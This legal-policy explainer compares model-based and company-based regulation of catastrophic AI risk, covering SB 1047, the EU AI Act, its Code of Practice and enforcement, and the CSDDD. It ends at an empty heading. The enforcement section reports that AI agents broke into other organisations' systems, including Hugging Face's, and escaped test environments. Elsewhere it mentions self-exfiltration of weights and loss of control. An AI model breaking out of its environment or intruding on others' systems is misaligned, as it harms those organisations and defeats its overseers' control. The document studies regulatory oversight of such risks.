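# Regulating AI models or AI companies: which kind of law suits catastrophic risk

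## What does it mean to regulate a model rather than a company?

Governments that want to prevent an AI catastrophe can write two kinds of law. A model-level rule applies to a particular AI model because of its properties, such as the amount of computation used to train it. A company-level rule applies to a firm and its conduct as a whole, whatever models it owns; American writers call this entity-based regulation. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, mainly sets model-level rules. Due diligence law, which requires large companies to look for and prevent harm connected with their activities, is an example of company-level regulation. Both approaches are older than AI. American law regulates medicines drug by drug and many financial institutions according to the size of the firm, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation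 in Frontier AI Governance*.

### Models, systems and release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, treats models as components. They become AI systems once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. One model can be part of thousands of systems, so a rule on the model can settle some questions once instead of separately for each system.

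The Act calls a model that can do many different things a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough indicator of whether a model qualifies. They set the threshold at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations still falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. "Frontier model" is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can stop being one when more capable models appear.

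Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. Statutes differ on which harms count. The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. The bill used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does what would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

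The AI Act's "systemic risk" is wider and can include a threat to fundamental rights that kills nobody. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

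Most EU product duties apply when somebody places a product on the market. For a model, that means first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. A free download can count, and so can access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, covers providers that place a model on the EU market wherever they are based, including in California.

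Internal deployment is the use of a model or system inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Engineers might have the model write the company's code, or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, the company might use it to make money on financial markets. The difference between a model and a system matters legally here. For AI systems, Article 2 of the Act mentions both placing on the market and "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a system, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

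### Trigger and substance

People debating whether to regulate models or companies often conflate two choices, a law's trigger and its substance. The trigger is the fact that makes the law apply, such as a model's training compute or a company's revenue. The substance is what the law then requires.

A model can trigger a law that regulates the company. A legislature could, for example, require any developer with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations to vet its staff, protect its algorithmic secrets and maintain sound internal governance. None of these duties would concern that model in particular. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such hybrids could be a sensible intermediate step, though they prefer a trigger based on the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans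 to in the current one.

The opposite mixture is possible too. They also suggest that a developer covered by the law because of its spending might have to keep an up-to-date model spec, a public document on how a model should behave, for every model it offers to the public. The company's budget would trigger the law, but the duty would apply to individual models.

Combining the two choices gives a grid with four cells. The middle column below is for laws that impose both kinds of duty, which fall on the border between the left-hand and right-hand cells.

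| | Duties about the product | On the border | Duties about the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A product or model triggers the law** | Drug approval | SB 1047 (vetoed); EU AI Act | Hybrid: one model above 10^26 operations brings in the whole developer (proposal) |
| **A company triggers the law** | A model spec for each public model of a big spender (proposal) | | CSDDD |

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD, 2024/1760, as amended in 2026) selects companies by size and requires them to deal with harm to people and the environment across their activities, though its duties do not yet apply. The AI Act falls between regulating models and regulating companies because it requires both evaluations of the model and measures such as cybersecurity and incident reporting, which depend on how the company runs.

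Ball and Ramakrishnan treat SB 1047 as the leading American example of model-based regulation, and its trigger was indeed a property of the model. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A state agency would have had to revise the compute figures by 2027 and every year after. The main fines also depended on the model. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the fine for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, however rich the developer.

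The term "model-based" describes what triggered SB 1047, but only part of what the bill required. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for following it, and build the means to shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, including its internal controls. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The whistleblower clause would have protected employees who reported a dangerous model, even if the bill did not cover that model.

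### One model, from training to release

Suppose a large developer finishes training a powerful general-purpose model on 1 March, uses it in-house until 1 June, and then releases it in California and the EU. The training run took 2×10^26 operations and cost $200 million. When would each kind of law first apply?

A company-level law would apply before any of this. Under a directive like the CSDDD, once its duties apply, a large enough company has to carry out due diligence continuously, regardless of what happens to this particular model. (Whether the obligation extends to the dangers of an AI model is a separate question.) Similarly, under the $1 billion spending test, a developer would come under the law in the year it planned to spend the money, if it wasn't covered already.

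SB 1047 would also have required the developer to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a written protocol in place before training began. More duties would have applied before the model was first used for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, with an exception for legal compliance. Having the model write ordinary company software would have counted as such a use. Before that first use, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited the use. The developer would also have had to submit a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the first use.

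Under the AI Act, the obligations clearly apply from 1 June, when the developer places the model on the EU market. Recital 97 ties them to that event and excludes earlier research and development from the definition of a general-purpose model. It also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and lawyers disagree about what this means for the three months of internal use.

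A law based on drug approval would also apply at release, but it would require a regulator to review the evidence and approve the model before anyone could sell it. American drug law requires permission even before a company tests a new compound on people, so a close copy might cover some earlier trials with outside users.

This order does not match the division between laws that regulate models and laws that regulate companies. SB 1047 and the AI Act both have a model trigger, yet SB 1047 would have governed all three months of in-house use, while the AI Act clearly applies only at the end of them. They differ because they tie their duties to different events, and a legislature can choose that event whether it regulates models or companies.

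### Where the debate came from

The AI Act took its form from EU product safety law. Its definitions include conformity assessment, recall, market surveillance authorities and the CE marking found on toys and kettles. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still describes one class of high-risk AI systems as subject both to the Act and to EU legislation on particular products. Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the first draft did not include general-purpose models, and connects their later addition with the rapid spread of generative AI. The Act now applies a legal form made for finished products to models that developers keep altering and may use for months before anybody outside the company sees them.

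In 2023 researchers began to propose rules specifically for frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave three reasons for regulating them separately: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and enforcement, possibly through licensing. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, because many precautions must be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute.

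Toner and Fist, writing about workshops that two American research centres held that summer, had the same difficulty. A "frontier" model might mean one at the cutting edge or any model above some level of risk, a group that keeps growing as the field advances. They favoured the first meaning. They also thought that best practice on risk management was too immature to write into law, so governments should start by finding out what developers were building, for example through a registry of large models.

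California's legislature went further with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting.

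Neither objection is an argument for regulating companies. The objection about settings supports use-based regulation, a third approach that puts duties on particular applications of AI, such as hiring or lending. The objection about small models would also apply to a trigger based on company size, since a small company can make a small model.

The same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their advice appeared in June 2025 as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report did not endorse any bill, but it described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advised lawmakers to prepare to change what the thresholds measure, as well as the numbers at which they are set.

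A month later, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating developers. They would keep some model-level duties but put them inside a law that covers the company, mainly because frontier companies change more slowly than their models.

One argument for regulating models is that a dangerous capability belongs to a particular model, and much of what a large company does has no bearing on it, so model-specific rules target the danger more precisely than firm-wide duties. The opposing argument is that only company-level duties can cover culture, incentives, internal use and unreleased models. SB 1047 is a counterexample, at least for internal use, because its training-compute threshold would have brought in-house use under the law from the first day. The bill would have done less about culture and incentives, mainly through the whistleblower clause, the annual audit and making senior staff responsible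 for the protocol.

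## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

The AI Act requires fairly little of most general-purpose models. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Article 53 requires it to write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the final Code of Practice, describes these obligations. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The duties that matter for catastrophic risk are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

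### How a model comes to carry systemic risk in law

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above the 10^25 threshold. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts it had appointed by June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The criteria include the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools. A very widely used model could therefore come under the heavier duties even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

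Legally, then, compute is evidence of capability. The Commission has to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the figure as "currently under review". (Whether compute is a good measure in the first place is a separate argument.)

A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks run from the moment the model meets the condition or the moment "it becomes known that it will be met", which can be much earlier. The developer discussed earlier, whose training run took 2×10^26 operations, would pass 10^25 on the fifth day if the run lasted a hundred days at a steady pace. But developers allocate computing power well in advance, as the Commission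 points out in its answers, so this one would have known before the run began that it would pass 10^25. The notice would reach the Commission at least three months before the release on 1 June.

The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must convince the Commission that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. Otherwise the model stays in the class. A provider gains little by not notifying, because the Commission can designate a model it discovers itself. If the Commission has designated a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

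Developers keep altering their models, so the law has to define when an altered model counts as a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which the law firm Freshfields summarises in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), treat everything from the first large pre-training run onwards as the same model, through development, release and use. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change is significant, which the guidelines assume when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be about 6.7×10^25 operations, far more than a typical customer would use for fine-tuning. In practice, the original developer would remain responsible for nearly every version of the model.

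### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the broadest of these. It covers the sources of a risk as well as the risk itself, and it mentions risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission relies on that wording to argue that some obligations begin before release, but this is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and testing.

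Article 55 still applies when a provider releases its model as open source. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission warns that users can remove safeguards more easily once the weights are public, and that the provider may therefore need to assess and mitigate risks before release.

Unlike a new drug, a model needs no regulator's approval before release. The provider tests its own model and judges the results, and the Commission can challenge that judgment afterwards. The Act also specifies very little about how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain, so two developers could read Article 55 in good faith and do very different amounts of work.

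### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

The Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process involving nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's page about the Code, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies with duties under Article 55.

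A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, a standing policy for all its models with systemic risk. The framework sets out when the company will run evaluations, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add when a model reaches a more dangerous tier of capability. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release.

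Next, the company applies the framework to the model by identifying possible risks, testing for them and estimating how likely and severe they are. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists four kinds of risk that come up every time: AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company should release the model "only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels".

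The company mostly decides what level of risk is acceptable, since it writes the criteria. The Code requires it to write them in advance, justify them and show how it applied them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore see when a company relaxes its standards shortly before a launch. The Code does less about a company whose standards were lax from the start, unless the AI Office is willing to argue that they fall short of Article 55.

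The company puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model is released, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and running lighter evaluations, and updates the report when something important changes.

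The security measures start before a model is released, because anyone who steals its weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. A signatory decides which attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and company insiders, and protects the weights accordingly.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days after learning of its model's involvement to first report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends further reports until it has dealt with the incident.

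### Who signed, and what they gain

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to catastrophic risk.

A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. However, signing does not create a presumption that the company complies. EU product law usually gives that presumption to manufacturers that follow an official technical standard, so signatories have less legal certainty than those manufacturers do. Signing can still count in a company's favour if it is fined, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when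 it sets the amount.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that its measures are adequate. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code is in practice the standard even for companies that rejected it, though a court might disagree.

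### Is this product law?

A good part of the Code concerns the company. A signatory commits to assigning responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Somebody at board level oversees the risk, senior managers are responsible for managing it, and other staff monitor the managers' work and check that the whole system works. They all need enough money, staff, information and computing power to do their jobs.

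Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the signatory also promises to promote a "healthy risk culture". CSET's examples are regularly reminding employees of the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions internally. The Code also mentions incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Measure 8.3 does not change the EU's separate directive on whistleblowers, so a signatory's own reporting policy cannot replace legal protection.

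The table below separates the parts of the regime by what they attach to.

| Part of the regime | What it attaches to | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and notification | One model | Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
| Evaluation | One model | Act, Article 55; steps in the Code |
| Model Report | One model | Code |
| Safety framework | All the company's models with systemic risk | Code |
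| Cybersecurity | The model and the infrastructure that holds it | Act, Article 55; steps in the Code |
| Incident reporting | An event involving a model, through a permanent process in the company | Act, Article 55; deadlines in the Code |
| Responsibility, resources and risk culture | The organisation | Code |
| Maximum fine | The company's worldwide turnover | Act, Article 101 |

"Product law" describes the trigger well, because a company with no model in the systemic-risk class has no duties under Article 55, however large or careless it is. The duties also depend on when each model reached the market. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the same company can have one model under the full rules and an older one that is still exempt. Arab 48 points out that a developer's name does not determine which obligations apply.

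The label "product law" is a less accurate description of the Act's substance, because cybersecurity and incident reporting depend on how the company runs. Conventional product laws can also contain such duties. EU rules on medical devices, for example, require manufacturers to run a quality management system. Calling the Act product law is fair as long as this isn't taken to mean that it can only deal with the finished product.

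The explicit commitments on culture and responsibility are in the Code, which is voluntary, so they don't show that the Act already regulates companies. Article 55 doesn't mention them. The AI Office could argue that a company with confused responsibilities and frightened employees cannot be assessing and mitigating risk properly. That argument seems reasonable, but the Office would have to connect the bad culture to a failure under the Act, because it could not fine a company simply for breaking Measure 8.3.

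The commitments are also narrower than those of a general company law, because they concern only systemic risk from the company's models. They would not cover a developer's treatment of its suppliers, or a reckless project that involves no covered model.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has a series of powers over providers, each generally more intrusive than the last.

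The AI Office can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. It can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

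According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but not with Article 55. For safety, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its own evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. So an order to fix a dangerous model seems to require an evaluation first, which takes access, time and skilled staff. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the text doesn't attach that condition to this power. All of these measures must be necessary and appropriate. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

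Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply only to intentional or negligent conduct, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, failing to answer a request, supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

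The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the maximum fine rises with the company's turnover, even though the AI Act has a model trigger. If the developer in the example had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Under SB 1047, the limit for a first violation would have been $20 million, a tenth of what the model cost to train.

The AI Act's rules on models let the Commission request information and examine the model. Before the Commission asks for access, the AI Office may discuss internal testing and safeguards with the provider. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes staff interviews and inspections of a company's premises as powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. An inspector might therefore visit a developer to investigate its chatbot,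 but the rules on models do not themselves give the AI Office a general right to enter the premises and question the safety team. That limit would matter a good deal to anyone trying to enforce a commitment about culture, which is hard to judge from documents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office started with informal conversations, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it prefers these as a first step and planned to continue them after its formal powers took effect. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more accurate because his firm works for the kind of company that received the requests.

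Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab 48 instead describes more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, answering questions about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most of the initial requests were about copyright and transparency, and that fewer companies were asked about catastrophic risk.

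The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and it isn't entirely clear whether the recipients had to answer. For AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, and Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is "finable on its own". No court has ruled on this yet.

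The European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether the providers' models ran in environments that the models could not break out of.

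Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The two companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, including Hugging Face's. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Constantin notes that her outlet could not independently verify the Euronews report.

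The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once the model escapes and affects the EU market, but some lawyers disagree. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that, as of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. So far it has only asked questions, which is quite normal for a regulator a few months into its job. There is therefore almost no evidence yet about whether the duties make models safer.

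The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The whistleblower tool may be unusually useful for its cost, since employees know things about a company's culture that no Model Report would contain.

Staffing is a more obvious weakness. The office has around 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and many of them work on other parts of the Act. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported 140 employees, 40 of them working on AI safety. In July, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Five members of the European Parliament had already warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. They included Brando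 Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

The Commission also faces obstacles that more staff would not remove. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, and American export controls contributed to the delay. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access, but most of the relevant providers are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

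## What would general due diligence law require of an AI developer?

The AI Act focuses on the model and covers the company only where the model's safety depends on it. The CSDDD, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), focuses on the company and the harm connected with its business. It has no rules specifically for AI models, but it doesn't exempt AI companies.

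No developer has duties under it yet. A directive of this kind binds companies through national laws, which member states must adopt by 26 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The duties start on 26 July 2029, except for reporting, which begins with financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030. These dates come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package called Omnibus I, which cut the law back before it had ever applied. What remains covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. (Which AI developers are that large is a separate question.)

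No authority has applied the directive to catastrophic AI risk, so any account of what it would require of an AI developer is an inference from its wording. Legislators wrote that wording mainly with raw materials and manufacturing in mind.

### The cycle

Due diligence is a repeating process. The recitals to the original directive describe its main duties as "obligations of means" (Council of the European Union, 2024). A company must take "appropriate measures", but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs. Article 3 defines these measures as ones that can deal with the harm effectively, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company.

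| Step | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate (Article 7) | Write a due diligence policy with a code of conduct, after consulting employees, and build due diligence into its risk management | Review every 24 months, and update after a significant change |
| Identify (Article 8) | Find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then assess those areas in depth | None |
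| Rank (Article 9) | If it can't deal with everything at once, start with the most severe and likely harms | A "reasonable time" before it turns to the rest |
| Prevent or end (Articles 10 and 11) | Prevent or mitigate potential harm, and end or minimise actual harm | Action plans "without undue delay" |
| Remedy (Article 12) | Make good any harm that it caused or jointly caused | None |
| Hear complaints (Article 14) | Run a complaints procedure and a channel for anonymous or confidential tips | None |
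| Monitor (Article 15) | Check whether its measures work | Every five years, after a significant change, and when new risks may have arisen |
| Report (Article 16) | Publish an annual statement | Twelve months after the end of the financial year |

Under Article 13, the company must also consult the people its business affects when it identifies harms, draws up action plans and designs remedies.

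### Does an AI catastrophe count as harm?

The directive's term for harm is "adverse impact". It covers environmental damage that breaches listed rules and impacts on people that result from the abuse of a human right. An annex lists the rights, and the first is the right to life, interpreted in line with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

A pandemic that kills thousands of people affects the right to life, but it's less clear that the deaths would result from an *abuse* of that right if the developer's only contribution was a model that somebody else misused. The annex gives one example of such an abuse, in which a company's security guards kill a person because the company failed to instruct or control them. This counts as an abuse even if nobody at the company wanted the death, so failing to control something dangerous can apparently be enough.

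The example fits fairly well when the company runs an AI agent, since the agent, like a guard, acts for the company and under its control. It fits a released model less well, because the person who makes the weapon has no connection to the company. But the annex makes clear that the example isn't exhaustive. A developer that knew from its own tests that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and released it without safeguards, would struggle to argue that the resulting deaths had nothing to do with the right to life. Mass death from AI therefore probably falls within the definition, at least when the developer was careless.

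For human rights that the annex doesn't list, the company must have been able to foresee the risk. This condition doesn't apply to the right to life, but foreseeability would still matter in practice, because a company can hardly take appropriate measures against a danger that nobody could have anticipated.

The directive covers potential impacts as well as those that have already occurred. Potential impacts matter far more for catastrophic risk, since a company can do very little to repair a pandemic afterwards. The directive sets no minimum probability for them. It measures severity by the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible and whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier situation. A catastrophe would be about as severe as possible by all three measures.

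Some catastrophes that other laws cover would not count as adverse impacts under the CSDDD. Its annex contains no general right to property, so a cyberattack that did enormous damage to infrastructure, which is a critical harm under SB 1047, would count only if it also harmed the environment or people's listed rights. Losing control of an AI system isn't an adverse impact in itself either, though it could cause one. The AI Act's concept of "systemic risk" is broader here. By July 2031 the Commission must consider whether the annex should cover further harms, such as harm to good governance.

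### The company's own operations and everyone else's

A company has to look for harm in its own operations, in those of its subsidiaries, and in those of business partners within its "chain of activities".

The directive doesn't define "own operations", but in ordinary language the term would include everything a developer does itself, such as training and testing a model, storing the weights, using the model to write code and deciding when to release it. On that reading, the directive would cover internal deployment without a special rule. It also has no equivalent of the AI Act's exemption for research and development, so a model that the company never releases would be covered like any other part of the business.

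On the supply side, the chain of activities covers partners that design, make, transport or supply anything that goes into the company's product or service. For an AI developer, these could include chip makers, data-centre operators and firms whose workers label training data.

On the customer side, the chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It doesn't cover what customers do with the product. The Council's text also leaves out every downstream partner connected with the company's services. A developer that sells access through an API is probably providing a service, so it may have no downstream chain at all. If it publishes the weights for download, and they count as a product, the website that hosts them might be part of the chain, but the people who download them would not be.

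The chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of a product under export control once an authority has approved its export. If the EU ever added model weights to its list of goods with both civilian and military uses, due diligence could therefore cover fewer activities for the most dangerous models than for others, and export control law would have to cover the rest.

On one reading, a customer's use of a released model to make a weapon falls entirely outside the directive, because the harm arises from the customer's activities and legislators chose to leave customers out. That choice would have no effect if every sale counted as the seller's own operation.

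On the other reading, the developer contributes to the harm through its own decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The directive's list of preventive measures includes changes to "design and distribution practices". According to the recitals, a company must deal with harm that it causes alone or jointly with its business partners, even if outsiders are also causing it. A company also causes harm jointly if it "substantially facilitates" a partner's harmful act and its contribution is more than minor or trivial. A firm that pays for API access would count as a business partner under the directive's definition, but an anonymous person who downloads the weights would not.

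The broader reading has real support, but mostly in the recitals, which are not binding. For ordinary misuse by customers, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail because it fits the limits of the chain better. The broader reading is stronger where the developer's own failure is central to the harm. If a criminal steals weights that the developer failed to protect, or an agent escapes from a badly designed internal test, the developer can't easily blame someone else's operations.

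### Why the law leaves out most customers

The limit on the customer side matters much more for a technology company than for a clothing company. Abuses in the clothing trade often happen in factories and on farms, and the recitals single out raw materials and manufacturing as stages where harm may occur. Much of the danger from an AI model begins when somebody uses it, so a rule that ignores use could miss most of the misuse risk.

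A second argument for wider coverage is that it would be consistent with international standards. The directive's recitals borrow their categories from voluntary frameworks on responsible business, under which a company may cause harm, contribute to it or be "directly linked to" it. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply the "directly linked" category to a company's products and services, and don't limit it to their distribution. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive was also broader than the final law, since its "value chain" included the use of a product.

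The recitals only partly explain the narrower definition. They note that other EU laws, such as export controls on cyber-surveillance software, already deal with some harmful uses, but they don't explain why the directive should leave out the downstream side of services.

A practical defence is that companies have more influence over suppliers than over buyers. A carmaker can threaten to stop buying from a steel mill, but it has little control over who drives its cars. This defence works for open-weight models, which the developer can't take back, but it works badly for an API, where every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can refuse requests or close an account, which gives it more control over how people use its product than all but a few manufacturers have ever had.

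The 2026 amendments kept the definition of the chain but narrowed much of the rest of the directive. In the recitals, the European Union quoted a report on competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU also argued that the largest companies have the most influence and the most resources to do due diligence well. The amendments greatly reduced the number of companies covered. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* shows that the 2022 proposal would have covered some foreign companies with as little as €40 million in EU turnover, if at least half of their worldwide turnover came from listed sectors. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which monitors companies' human rights records, describes the amendments as a "massive rollback", though it still considers the directive a landmark.

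The amendments do suggest one respectable reason for leaving misuse out. Their recitals explain that due diligence complements specific laws, including those on product safety, and doesn't replace them. On this view, the AI Act should deal with the dangers of a released model, while the CSDDD covers the business behind it. The directive also lets member states set additional due diligence duties for specific products, services or situations, partly so that they can respond to emerging risks. A national law on powerful general-purpose models might qualify, but one covering the whole technology sector would not. (The AI Act might restrict such a national law separately.)

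### One developer and a model that could help make a biological weapon

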